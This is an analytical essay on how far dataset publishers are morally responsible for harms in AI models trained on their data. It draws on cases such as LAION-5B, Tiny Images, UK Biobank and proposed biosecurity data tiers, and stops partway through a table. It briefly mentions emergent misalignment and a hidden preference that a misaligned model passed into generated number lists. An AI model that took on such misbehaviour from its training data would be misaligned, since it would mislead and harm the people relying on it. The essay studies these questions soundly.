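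In 2011, Common Crawl made the same argument for keeping spam, since people who build spam filters need examples. It now tries to avoid spam, partly because its crawler can get stuck in networks of junk pages. Staff intervene by hand only for spam, so Common Crawl is willing to curate when a problem interferes with its own work. This doesn't show that it should also remove hate speech, because spam makes the archive worse for nearly everyone, while hate speech is useful to some researchers.

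The director told Baack that removing pages to change what a language model does is the wrong approach, and that filtering belongs "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". This works only if users filter well. Of the 47 language models from 2019 to October 2023 that Baack looked at, at least 30 had used filtered versions of Common Crawl. Most developers had used a version filtered by somebody else, such as C4. The makers of those versions did not revise their filters in response to criticism. A fault such as the bias in C4's word list can therefore affect many models whose developers appear to be using filtered data.

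Common Crawl and LAION each relied on the next organisation to be more careful. After the abuse images were found, Common Crawl's director told O'Brien and Hadero that it had been "incumbent on" LAION to scan what it took from the archive. LAION had already warned developers not to use its raw data in products.

Common Crawl knew without an audit that its archive contained hate speech. Baack cites an earlier outside analysis that found a "significant amount" of hate speech and sexually explicit material in it. More than 80% of the tokens used to train GPT-3, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. It would be hard to trace any of the model's harmful answers to particular pages.

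Baack suggests several changes Common Crawl could make without deleting any pages. It could measure how much toxic material each crawl contains, label pages by language and explain more clearly whose views the archive leaves out. It could also change its terms of use to require developers who train on its data to say so and to document how they prevent harmful outputs. These are modest demands on an organisation that now promotes its role in training language models, although it had only three employees when Baack studied it.

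A 2025 dispute showed that Common Crawl can do, or is willing to do, little about material it has already released. PPC Land reports Alex Reisner's finding that the archives contain millions of articles from newspapers and magazines that charge readers. Many news websites send the full text first and then run code that hides it from nonsubscribers. Common Crawl's software never runs that code, so it saves the whole article.

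In *Setting the Record Straight* (2025), Common Crawl denies evading paywalls or misleading publishers who ask it to remove articles. It says it can't edit its archive files without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. A search may therefore miss an article that is still in the files developers download.

The dispute is about copyright, but a person whose private details were in an old crawl would face the same difficulty. A publisher can replace a dataset instead of editing it, as LAION did. This would be more expensive for Common Crawl, whose archive had reached about 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) by mid-2023, than for LAION, which had to replace only a list of links and descriptions.

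### Wikimedia's assessment

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has published a human rights impact assessment on how AI and machine learning interact with its projects. According to its announcement, *Making sure AI serves people and knowledge stays human*, the assessment is meant to help Wikimedia understand the effects on human rights. Such an assessment considers possible harms in general, while the investigations of LAION-5B and Tiny Images began with specific material in the data.

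Wikimedia can be sure that many models will use its content, though it can't know all of them. Johnson, Kaffee and Redi (2024), two of whom work for the Wikimedia Foundation, report in *Wikimedia data for AI* that AI developers use this content extensively in pretraining, later training and tests of finished models.

Some of the biases in Wikipedia's content are also predictable. Tarkowski and Valdelli (2026) explain in *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* that Wikipedia requires articles to cite sources, and that the early web made sources from richer countries the easiest to cite. A developer can therefore expect thinner coverage of other countries.

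Johnson and colleagues want developers to address such problems by using material in more languages, and they call for tests of whether language models follow Wikimedia's principles. They don't propose removing articles. Publishing a test is a promising option for a data publisher, because a developer can run it on a finished model that the publisher has never seen.

Individual errors in Wikipedia are unusually easy to correct, because a volunteer can edit an article in minutes. But developers usually train on a copy from a particular date, so a model may keep repeating an error after Wikipedia has fixed it.

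Tarkowski and Valdelli are more concerned about harm from AI to Wikipedia than the reverse. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of Wikipedia's human visitors who came from search engines fell from 48% to 36%, which threatens its supply of editors and donations. They want the Wikimedia movement to negotiate terms with developers and help build public alternatives, rather than close off its content or accept whatever AI companies do with it. The Swiss Wikimedia association commissioned their paper, which doesn't represent the Wikimedia Foundation's position. Publishers that negotiated such terms could also ask developers to report harm, which few publishers of free data can do now.

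### Finding faults in open and closed datasets

Thiel could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. He told Hendrix that other image generators probably have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders can't check data that companies keep secret. LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect and improve them.

Prabhu and Birhane found photographs of children used without consent in Open Images, a dataset published by Google, and confirmed this with the person who had uploaded them. They suspected that JFT-300M, a related Google collection of more than 300 million pictures, had similar problems, but they could not check because it was private. Secrecy also makes biased models harder to explain. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) notes that researchers could trace the gender and racial biases of early language models to the texts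 they were trained on, but that larger datasets and undisclosed sources now hinder this work.

The number of known scandals doesn't reliably show which publishers are most careless. If critics punish only the publishers whose faults they can see, others will have a reason to keep their data private. Thiel observed that newer versions of Stable Diffusion had improved, but that some of the change came with less information about their training data.

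Openness can also cause harm. Prabhu and Birhane used a commercial image search to find the names of women in ImageNet's non-consensual photographs. They told the dataset's curators but did not publish where the pictures were, because a blackmailer could have identified the women the same way. Anyone who downloaded the pictures behind LAION-5B's links without checking them first probably obtained illegal images.

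Publishing a dataset does not mean that anyone will inspect it. Tiny Images was public for more than ten years before Prabhu and Birhane described its slurs. A publisher that relies on outsiders to find faults should at least provide a contact address and someone who will respond. Thiel's investigation began with a person who had tried to report the problem without success.

Outsiders have also been much better at finding harm in the data than at predicting harm through a model. Stanford researchers could compare pictures with lists of known abuse images, and anyone could read the labels in Tiny Images. No such list exists for combinations of legal pictures that would enable a model to create abuse images. People discovered how dangerous Stable Diffusion 1.5 was by using it, when it was already on many computers. Its developers could have tested it for this danger before release.

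Thiel wants companies with closed models to let outsiders audit their training data, though he does not think every dataset has to be free to download. Audits would make faults easier to find without giving everyone a copy. Re-LAION's gated access is a similar compromise, since researchers can still inspect the data but have to identify themselves.

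## How much control can a publisher keep after release?

LAION can reject people who apply for access to Re-LAION, whereas anyone could download LAION-5B. A publisher can also forbid certain uses in the licence, let people work on the data only on computers it supervises, or withdraw the data. The history of face-recognition datasets shows how well licences and withdrawal work, and publishers of genetic data have tried the stricter controls.

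### Licence terms

A dataset's licence sets the terms on which people may use, change and share the data. Many research datasets have a licence that allows only non-commercial research. Adding such a licence takes the publisher almost no effort, but the publisher has to discover any breach itself before it can act, and most developers don't disclose what data their models were trained on.

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, examined how such terms had worked for several image datasets. One was Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, whose creators searched the web for pictures of 100,000 supposed celebrities. According to *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, these included journalists and privacy advocates who were not public figures and had not agreed to be included. The dataset's licence allowed only non-commercial research.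 Peng and colleagues found 21 code repositories offering models trained on the dataset, of which only three kept that restriction and 18 used licences that allow commercial use.

Trained models create a loophole in dataset licences. A company that trained a model on ImageNet for a product would fairly clearly break ImageNet's non-commercial licence. Downloading a model someone else trained on ImageNet has much the same effect, and popular programming tools such as PyTorch and Keras include such models. Representatives of both told users that commercial use was generally fine, but neither would give an official answer. One developer wrote that nearly everyone assumes data licences don't apply to trained models, because it would be "extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues take no position on whether commercial use of these models is legal, and they describe their evidence,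 which includes 14 online discussions, as anecdotal.

Sometimes the restriction comes from the people who supplied the material. The face photographs in MegaFace, for example, had Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on conditions its creator chooses. A photographer who wanted to object to commercial use would first have to learn that their picture was in MegaFace and which companies had it.

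A ban on commercial use can also fail to cover the uses people fear most. DukeMTMC, a collection of videos of students on Duke University's campus, had such a ban, but a government that uses the videos to improve its surveillance isn't a commercial user. Publishers can write more specific terms. The Montreal Data License, for example, lets them restrict the models that people train on their data. But a licence can forbid only what developers choose to do, and they don't choose emergent misalignment. The most a licence could do about it is require developers to test their models.

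### Gated access

With gated access, people must apply, identify themselves or accept conditions before they receive the data. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a government agency that funds medical research, uses a strict form of gated access for human genetic data. Researchers submit a request that names everyone who will use the data, and a committee of agency staff decides whether to approve it. Approved users may not pass the data to anyone else without NIH's written permission.

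In March 2025, NIH extended this rule to models. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies generative models trained on the controlled data, including their weights, as "Data Derivatives". Researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved the use, but they may share them only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep a model after the project ends, though they can ask to renew the project. They also may not enter the data into public AI tools. If Microsoft had enforced a rule like this for MS-Celeb-1M, none of the 21 repositories could have offered their models to the public.

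NIH explained its reasons two months later in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025). A model may memorise study participants' genetic data and reveal it to the model's users. NIH describes the ban on sharing as a temporary pause and asks for ways to prevent such leaks. The ban is therefore meant to protect the people in the data. It doesn't address whether a model discriminates or behaves unsafely, although it has the side effect of keeping a flawed model among approved users.

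With gated access, the publisher checks people before they receive the data but sees little of what they do afterwards. NIH knows who is bound by its agreement, but it would struggle to detect a researcher who kept a copy of a model on a private computer.

### Secure environments

A publisher can let researchers use data without giving them copies. In a trusted research environment, approved researchers run their programs on computers that the publisher or a partner controls, and take away only results that have passed a check. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites several health projects that work this way, including OpenSAFELY in England, though none of these examples involves training large AI models.

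If developers have to train their models inside a secure environment, the publisher can test each finished model before it leaves. Licences and application forms alone don't provide that opportunity. For a hiring tool, the publisher could measure error rates for men and women instead of guessing them from the number of women in the data. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest requiring safety tests before a model leaves, and keeping the weights inside if the training data was highly hazardous. The publisher would still not know how a developer might later fine-tune an exported model.

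UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, shows how a publisher can lose control of data even when researchers must work on its platform. From 2012 it let approved researchers download data without names or addresses, on condition that they delete it when their project ended. In 2024 it began requiring nearly all of them to work on its online platform. Researchers could still download their results, and nobody checked whether these contained the volunteers' individual records.

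In April 2026, an anonymous researcher warned UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese shopping site. UK Biobank's oversight committee (2026) traced three listings to projects at Chinese hospitals. In two cases, someone not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's account. The committee believes that in all three cases people altered the data and then exported it in breach of their institution's agreement. The site's owner, Alibaba, removed the listings, apparently before anyone bought the data.

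UK Biobank banned the researchers and institutions involved and closed the platform to all users until it could check what they take out. It can demand that researchers delete older downloads, and its agreements allow it to audit whether they have. But it has found copies hard to control. According to The Next Web, UK Biobank sent 80 legal notices to the code-sharing site GitHub in the second half of 2025, asking the site to remove data that researchers had posted.

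### Tiers for biological data

Strict controls are expensive, so a publisher has to decide which data needs them. Bloomfield and colleagues propose sorting pathogen data into tiers, called Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of particular concern (the vast majority of biological data) | Open |
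| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species or avoid detection | Only for people with a verified identity |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses spread among people, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use, in a secure environment |
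| BDL-4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than the known forms | Screening in advance, in a secure environment |

The proposal would make people who create data judge its effect on models that don't exist yet. That judgment is more realistic for viruses than for deception or sycophancy, because virus data contains the specialised knowledge a dangerous model would need. Evo 2's poor performance on the viruses its developers excluded from training supports this. However, filtering by individual developers may not be enough. The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering worked but did not necessarily withstand later fine-tuning.

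The tiers depend on the assumption that a model can't learn the most dangerous things from a virus's genetic sequence alone, and also needs experimental results about what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that this is untested. Some models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will survive and spread. If this works more generally, the data in the lower tiers is more dangerous than its placement there implies.

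The tiers would cover only newly created data. The researchers want the US Congress to set up an independent board of experts to write the rules, which would apply to private companies and government-funded scientists. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review each classification by a fixed deadline, and scientists could appeal. Since data crosses borders easily, other countries would need similar rules.

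Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. But the proposal itself says that the researchers endorsed data controls more broadly, at a conference, so they do not necessarily support the five tiers. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), a related article in *Science*, also describes a general appeal.

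The most specific objection is that access controls could slow the response to an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus openly on 10 January 2020, before anyone knew there would be a pandemic. Vaccine developers were using early studies of the virus before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4, and even the genome would seem to belong in BDL-1.

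Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for pathogens that are causing a significant outbreak, but somebody would have to decide that an outbreak was significant while the evidence was still poor. The post otherwise praises the proposal, but it includes a request for an exception that doesn't depend on slow deliberation. An automatic exception for any new human virus would be faster, though it would also open access to data on a virus that might be very dangerous. That risk seems reasonable during an outbreak, when thousands of laboratories may need the data.

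Other critics emphasise the benefits of open tools. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* (2026) reports that many researchers expect biological AI to help defenders more than attackers, for instance by speeding up antitoxin design. It also notes that turning a digital design into a working protein is still the largest barrier to misuse. These points are stronger arguments against broad restrictions than against rules that leave nearly all data open. It is still unclear how broad the rules must be. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, supports tiered access but says it is an open question whether controlling data on human pathogens would be enough.

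Such tiers would be hard to apply to web text or photographs, because anyone with a web crawler can collect more. Producing new data about viruses takes expertise and money, so relatively few laboratories would have to follow the rules.

### Withdrawal

A publisher that regrets a release can stop offering the data. Peng and colleagues point out that this can reduce harm by making the data unavailable or by telling people to stop using it. They tested both effects on MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, which their creators took down in 2019 after critics objected to how the pictures were collected. The researchers analysed 946 papers that cited these two datasets, a third called Labeled Faces in the Wild, or datasets and models derived from any of the three.

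| After the withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Original files | Still on Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None found |
| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| Repositories still offering trained models | 20 | 0 |
| Papers in the sample that used the data in 2020 | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers citing each dataset, so the totals for 2020 were probably nearer 270 and 365. These estimates are still likely to be too low, because the researchers could not find every derived dataset. Although DukeMTMC's original files had disappeared, more papers in the sample used DukeMTMC than used MS-Celeb-1M, mostly through derived versions. One of these, a set of cropped pictures for recognising the same person on different cameras, was much more popular than the original.

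The creators also did little to discourage further use. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised publicly, but not through the dataset's official channels. Both datasets' websites stopped working properly, and the official copies of the licences were no longer available. A researcher who found MS-Celeb-1M on Academic Torrents might therefore not have known that its creators had withdrawn it, or that its licence prohibited redistribution.

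A clearer notice might have helped, but probably not enough. MIT explicitly asked people to delete Tiny Images, and *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) reports that papers used withdrawn image datasets hundreds of times in the months after the withdrawals. Journals and conferences could do more by refusing papers that use withdrawn data without a good reason, but they have no control over companies that don't publish.

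These counts are several years old and cover academic papers, so they don't show how many products still depend on withdrawn data. UK Biobank's notices to GitHub suggest that stray copies are still a problem. But UK Biobank has a list of the institutions that received its data and can ask each one to delete it. A publisher that allowed anonymous downloads can only post a notice and hope users see it.

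### What control costs

The most obvious drawback is lost research. UK Biobank's platform had tens of thousands of users, and its closure put projects around the world on hold, for which UK Biobank apologised. The University of Manchester was still preparing its researchers for a staged reopening in December, according to its *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026). Access can be slow even when nothing goes wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues note that NIH committees can take months to consider a request, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal.

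NIH bars users in certain "countries of concern" from its controlled data, as the University of Pittsburgh explains to its researchers. Poorer institutions may qualify for access but be unable to afford the required security, as the American medical informatics association AMIA (2026) warned NIH in comments on a draft policy that would extend controlled access. Secure environments shift much of that cost to whoever runs them, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared one. Without such funding, a small laboratory might be unable to publish its data.

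Control also makes outside audits, such as Thiel's search of LAION-5B, harder. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily judge what a biological model might be able to do if they can't see the data it learned from. NIH's rule that researchers give up their models when a project ends has a similar drawback, because nobody can test a model that no longer exists. A publisher can make audits easier by admitting auditors to its secure environment, but it would then be choosing who inspects its work.

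Despite these drawbacks, some data would not be available without controls. People would be less likely to give UK Biobank their medical records if anyone could download them. *Methods for safely sharing dual-use genetic data* adds that scientists may hold back pathogen genomes because they fear misuse. For data like this, gated access may lead to more research than if the only options were full openness and secrecy. The case for gating is weaker for ordinary web text, which developers can collect for themselves.

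### Does control increase the publisher's responsibility?

A publisher that keeps control of its data can be blamed for more, because it knows more about its users and can do more to stop them. Suppose a publisher knows that few of the successful applicants in its dataset of past job applications are women. If it releases the dataset openly, it can only guess that somebody will use it to build a hiring tool. If it requires users to request access, and a company's request says it plans to build such a tool, the publisher can foresee a particular harm and can refuse access or insist on a test of the tool. The publisher would then be at fault if it approved the request without reading it.

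UK Biobank accepted this kind of blame when it apologised for having "not moved quickly enough" in policing how researchers used its data. It knew that nobody was checking what left the platform, since it had agreed in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until such checks existed, though it could hardly have known that a particular postgraduate would borrow a colleague's login. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this case that an institution's oversight should continue after it grants access, in proportion to the risk, and that the institution should be accountable for later use of the data.

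This could tempt publishers into releasing data openly to avoid having to supervise anyone. But open release is also a decision, and a publisher can be blamed for it if the danger was clear and a practical alternative existed. Not knowing who downloaded the data would be a good excuse for the publisher of a recipe collection, but not for a laboratory that posted BDL-4 data on a public website.

The extra blame a publisher takes on also depends on which control it uses. An application form shows who the users are and what they say they plan to do, but not how their models will behave. A publisher that trains or tests models in its own secure environment could also learn how they behave, and would have little excuse for letting a model leave without checking the results. A small publisher that can't supervise anyone could still state plainly that it doesn't vet users, and ask for an email address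 before each download so it can tell them if the data is faulty or withdrawn.

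## When is a publisher morally responsible for what others build?

A publisher that tests models in its own secure environment knows a good deal about what its users build. Most publishers only post files, and strangers decide what to do with them. Such a publisher deserves part of the blame for harm done by a later model if four premises are true:

1. The data contributed to the harm.
2. The publisher could have foreseen harm of that kind.
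3. The publisher could have reduced the harm at reasonable cost.
4. The developer's own choices do not cancel the publisher's share.

The conclusion is only that the publisher bears some of the blame, and the developer's share may be much larger. Each premise faces a serious objection. Philosophers have debated versions of these objections for decades, mostly using cases about officials, criminals and shoppers.

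### One contributor among many

Thousands of people may have shaped a model, so it is hard to show that one dataset made it harmful. The same difficulty arises in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) finds it in machine learning too. Bias can enter with the choice of dataset and grow when developers choose between trained models, and different people may be in charge of each step. A publisher whose text is 1% of a training mix can fairly point out that nobody has shown the text had any effect.

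Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that the search for responsible individuals can go much further than people usually take it. Someone can be one cause of an outcome without being the main cause, and describing the outcome precisely makes causes easier to identify. After an oil spill, we may be able to say who skipped the usual safety precautions when drilling the well, even if we can't say who caused the environmental damage. Similarly, it may be impossible to say which dataset made a chatbot rude. But if an image classifier attaches a slur to people's photographs, and only one of its datasets used that slur as a label, the source is fairly clear.

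Publishers can also say that if they hadn't released the data, someone else would have. This is often true of text scraped from the web. Thompson rejects this excuse because everyone else who might have released the data could make it too, and then nobody would be responsible. In his view, an act still counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it when nobody else was ready to do the same.

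In many cases the publisher can't know whether its data made a difference. In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, the philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith explains that shoppers face a similar uncertainty. Buying one sweatshop T-shirt usually changes nothing, because shops reorder in batches, but occasionally a purchase triggers a new order. A regular shopper can therefore expect to trigger one eventually.

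A dataset may likewise make no difference to most models and a large difference to a few. Suppose it makes 1% of the models trained on it noticeably more harmful, and developers train 300 models on it. On average, three models will be affected. If the effects are independent, the probability that at least one model is affected is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The publisher could be nearly certain of contributing to some harm without being able to name a single affected model.

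### Foreseeing a kind of harm

This weakens the publisher's most natural defence, that it had never heard of the model. As more unknown developers use the data, it becomes more likely that at least one of their models will do harm, even though it becomes harder to predict which one.

People often have to take precautions against a kind of accident without knowing when or where it will happen. Thompson argues that an executive can be responsible for mistakes by drilling teams if the executive should have known that such mistakes were probable, for example because the teams had strong incentives to finish quickly. The executive need not have predicted which team would neglect which procedure. Similarly, a publisher of biographies labelled by occupation can foresee that some classifiers trained on them will misjudge women who are surgeons, even without knowing which employers will use the data.

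However, foreseeing some harm can be too easy a test of responsibility, because any widely used dataset will eventually contribute to some harm. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré discusses a theory that would limit responsibility, on which an act causes a harm only if it made that harm substantially more likely. If someone wrongly delays a passenger, who then takes a later plane that crashes, the delay did not cause the death, because later planes are no more likely to crash. But someone who wrongly blocks a footpath and forces a walker along a canal is responsible if the walker falls in, because the detour made that more likely.

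By this standard, a publisher needs some reason to think that its data is riskier than other data it could have released. A publisher of wrong medical answers has such a reason, while a publisher of recipes normally doesn't. Whether a harm is foreseeable also depends on how one describes it. Before 2025, someone who released bad advice about cars could foresee a model that gave bad car advice, but hardly one that suggested robbing a bank. Now that researchers have published experiments on emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour is also foreseeable, at least for people who can be expected to know the research.

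A publisher that foresaw no harm because it never looked at its data may still be responsible. Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the person is to blame for being ignorant, and culpable ignorance doesn't excuse. If ignorance always excused, publishers would have a reason not to look. Thompson rejects pleas of ignorance when the ignorance was deliberate or negligent, and he thinks the standard for negligence in large organisations should depend partly on how much is at stake. The difficulty of finding out must matter too. Reading the list of labels for Tiny Images would easily have revealed the slurs, so its creators' ignorance was culpable. But a publisher couldn't discover a preference for owls hidden in lists of numbers by reading them.

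A publisher can also be morally responsible without being certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, philosophers tend to analyse foresight as true belief, which is less demanding than knowledge. LAION's lead engineer admitted that illegal pictures might remain in LAION-5B, so LAION couldn't excuse itself by saying that nobody had yet proved they were there.

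What counts as negligent also changes over time. Cooper and colleagues note that programmers have long described bugs as inevitable, but that a bug starts to look like sloppy work once better tools can prevent it. Forecasts of unsafe behaviour are still too unreliable for a publisher to be negligent merely for not making one, but that could change if the forecasts improve.

### What it is reasonable to ask

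Many publishers are students, volunteers or small non-profits. If they had to test every dataset for every possible failure, many would stop publishing. Companies that keep their training data private would carry on as before, because outsiders can't see what is in it. Researchers would then have fewer open datasets to inspect, and closed datasets would be no safer.

This is a good argument against a demanding duty that applies equally to everyone, but a much weaker one against precautions that take a few hours, such as reading the labels, stating which model wrote the text or giving an address for complaints. A university laboratory with expert staff can reasonably do more than a hobbyist, and anyone should do more when the possible harm is a pandemic than when it is a rude chatbot. Openness also has value, so if the only way to remove a minor fault is to withhold a useful dataset, releasing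 it with a warning will often be better.

The objection about closed datasets is more about who gets criticised than who has duties. A company that trains on its own secret data has at least as much reason to screen it as a publisher does, and can also test the finished model. If the company escapes criticism only because nobody outside can see its data, outside audits would be a better response than excusing publishers who work in the open. Critics could also be more lenient with a publisher that discloses a fault than with one that hides it.

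The excuse that someone else would have released the data is stronger when the same files are available elsewhere, because withholding them may then prevent very little harm. This can be a good reason not to demand withdrawal, even though releasing the files still counts as a contribution. But it doesn't excuse a publisher from cleaning its own copy. Cleaning protects people affected by models trained on that copy, and if every publisher waited for the others to do it first, no clean copy would exist.

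### When someone else makes the final choice

Suppose the publisher was careless, but a developer later chose to put a biased hiring tool on the market. H.L.A. Hart and Honoré developed the best-known argument that such a choice relieves the earlier person of responsibility. According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), they held that the later choice normally does this when it is "free, deliberate, and informed", the person making it intends to exploit the situation, and the two people are not working together.

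Honoré gives a reason for some such limit. A student who passes an exam could not have done so without parents, teachers and perhaps a doctor. If everyone who contributed shared the success equally, it would no longer belong especially to the student. The same applies to failures. A developer who designs, tests and decides to sell a product has a similar claim to its successes, and should also answer for its faults.

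But developers often aren't informed. Someone who trains on lists of numbers without knowing that a misaligned model wrote them has not chosen to take that risk, so a publisher who knew and kept quiet can't use the developer's choice as an excuse. A clear warning in the datasheet helps prevent accidents, and it also shifts responsibility towards the developer by making their choice better informed.

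A publisher may share responsibility for a harm even when it results from someone else's informed choice. The philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed that the more expectable a later person's act is, the less it breaks the causal connection between an earlier person's act and the outcome. An act can be expectable because people commonly do such things, or because the earlier person had special information about this one. *Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers this approach, partly because of a man whose former lover burned him so badly with acid that he later requested euthanasia in Belgium. He chose carefully and knew what his choice meant, but the article argues that his attacker still caused his death because she had put him in a condition that drove even a resilient person to make that choice.

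Feinberg's principle is a matter of degree, which suits datasets because some uses are easier to predict than others. It would be surprising if somebody used a recipe collection to build a weapon, but not if they used labelled job applications to build a hiring tool. Sometimes the later act is what a precaution is meant to prevent. If a decorator leaves a client's house unlocked and a thief walks in, the thief acts freely, but keeping thieves out was the main reason to lock the door.

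### Contributing without taking part

A publisher that is complicit in someone else's wrongdoing can share responsibility for it. Philosophers disagree about whether complicity requires taking part in the wrongdoing. Lawford-Smith quotes Christopher Kutz's principle that people are accountable for wrongs in which they intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz wanted to explain, for instance, why each airman who bombed Dresden bears responsibility even though a single plane made little difference. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, this responsibility is in addition to what people owe for harm they cause directly.

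The principle could apply to LAION and the first version of Stable Diffusion. LAION accepted money from Stability AI and knew about the model, so the two organisations could be said to share a project. LAION might then be accountable for harm done by that project even if another dataset would have worked equally well. The principle does not cover harm done by strangers who download data for purposes the publisher never shared.

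Lawford-Smith also objects that Kutz's account spreads responsibility too widely. In her example, a man clears a park so that his workmates can play rugby, kicking picnickers' plates and spitting in their salad. On her reading of Kutz, the workmates are accountable for his behaviour because it served their game, which seems wrong.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less involvement but insist on a causal contribution. In *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they define complicity as a secondary contribution, actual or potential, to a wrong that someone else commits. Their earlier book, *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), compares this with donating to a Scout troop's project, where the donor contributes to the project without joining the troop. To be complicit, a person must contribute voluntarily. They must also know that they are contributing and that the other person's act is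 wrong, or be culpable for not knowing, but they need not want the wrong to happen. Their account fits data publishers much better than Kutz's does, since publishers rarely share a wrongdoer's aims.

A summary of the book, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, turns their assessment of blame into a formula:

blame = (*R* × *B* × *C*) + (*R* × *S*).

*R* stands for responsibility, which depends on whether the person acted voluntarily and what they knew or should have known. *B* is how bad the wrong was, *C* is how much the person contributed, and *S* is how far they shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The formula applies only to people who contributed.

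Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon (*B* = 1). A laboratory that openly posted dangerous virus data might have *R* = 0.9, *C* = 0.5 and *S* = 0, so its blame is 0.45. A web archive that contained a few relevant pages might have *R* = 0.3, *C* = 0.01 and *S* = 0, so its blame is 0.003. Nobody can measure these numbers, but multiplying them sensibly assigns no blame to a publisher who could not have known (*R* = 0), however terrible the outcome.

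Lawford-Smith lists the six factors Lepora and Goodin use to judge the size of a contribution to a wrong. These include how essential the contribution was, how close it was to the wrong and whether it can be undone. A data publisher is usually far from the final harm and seldom essential to it. But the publisher often can't undo a release, as Microsoft's withdrawal of MS-Celeb-1M showed, so it has more reason to take care beforehand.

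Complicity also requires someone else to have done wrong. If a developer tests a model thoroughly and still misses a fault, there may be no wrongdoing for the publisher to be complicit in. The publisher might still be to blame for its own carelessness, for instance if it knew about the fault in the data and left it out of the datasheet.

### Should responsibility follow knowledge and control?

A simpler view is that responsibility belongs to whoever knows how a model will be used and controls that use. This is usually the developer, who chooses the rest of the data, can test the finished model and decides whether to release it. The view explains why developers normally deserve more blame than publishers, and it avoids blaming people for products they could not inspect or stop.

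Knowledge and control often lie with different organisations. According to a review in Jotwell, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) found that the production, deployment and use of AI systems are split across chains of interdependent organisations, and that the organisations and the data flows between them keep changing. In an interview with the University of Cambridge (2023), Cobbe and Singh said that each participant sees a different part of the chain, which makes it difficult to judge what data suits a particular purpose. For example, the maker of a skin-cancer app controls the app, but only the hospital may know that a doctor had already found every photographed lesion suspicious.

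*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility according to each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, without making the organisation using the AI less accountable. By these criteria, a publisher's share is small when its data is one source among thousands and the developer can see all the important facts about it. The share grows when the publisher knows something important that nobody else can find out.

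Leaving all responsibility to the person in control also has a practical drawback, because people tend to think somebody else is in control. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers, who often regarded questions about harm as outside their power or responsibility. Some thought that dealing with harm was the job of the person before or after them in the chain. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder compares this with Nike, which at first disavowed responsibility for sweatshop conditions because a subcontractor made its shoes. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment.

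Common Crawl and LAION each expected the next organisation to remove harmful material. If a developer then relies on the data being clean, nobody screens it. This is less likely if each participant is responsible for what it can easily check, even if some checks overlap.

Some harm may remain for which nobody deserves much blame. Thompson concedes that a large organisation can do more damage than its members are individually responsible for. He therefore recommends naming people in advance to watch for and correct faults in how the organisation works, so that it is clear whom to blame if they don't. A dataset's publisher could similarly name a maintainer to receive complaints and revise the filters.

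### Four test cases

The argument gives different results for different datasets. The table shows which premises hold in four cases. Its entries about precautions refer to steps the publisher failed to take.

| Dataset | Did it contribute? | Was the kind of harm foreseeable? | Was there a reasonable further precaution? | Does the publisher's share survive others' choices? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pictures that include identifiable illegal images | Yes to harm in the data, uncertain for harm through a model | Yes | Yes | Yes for harm in the data |
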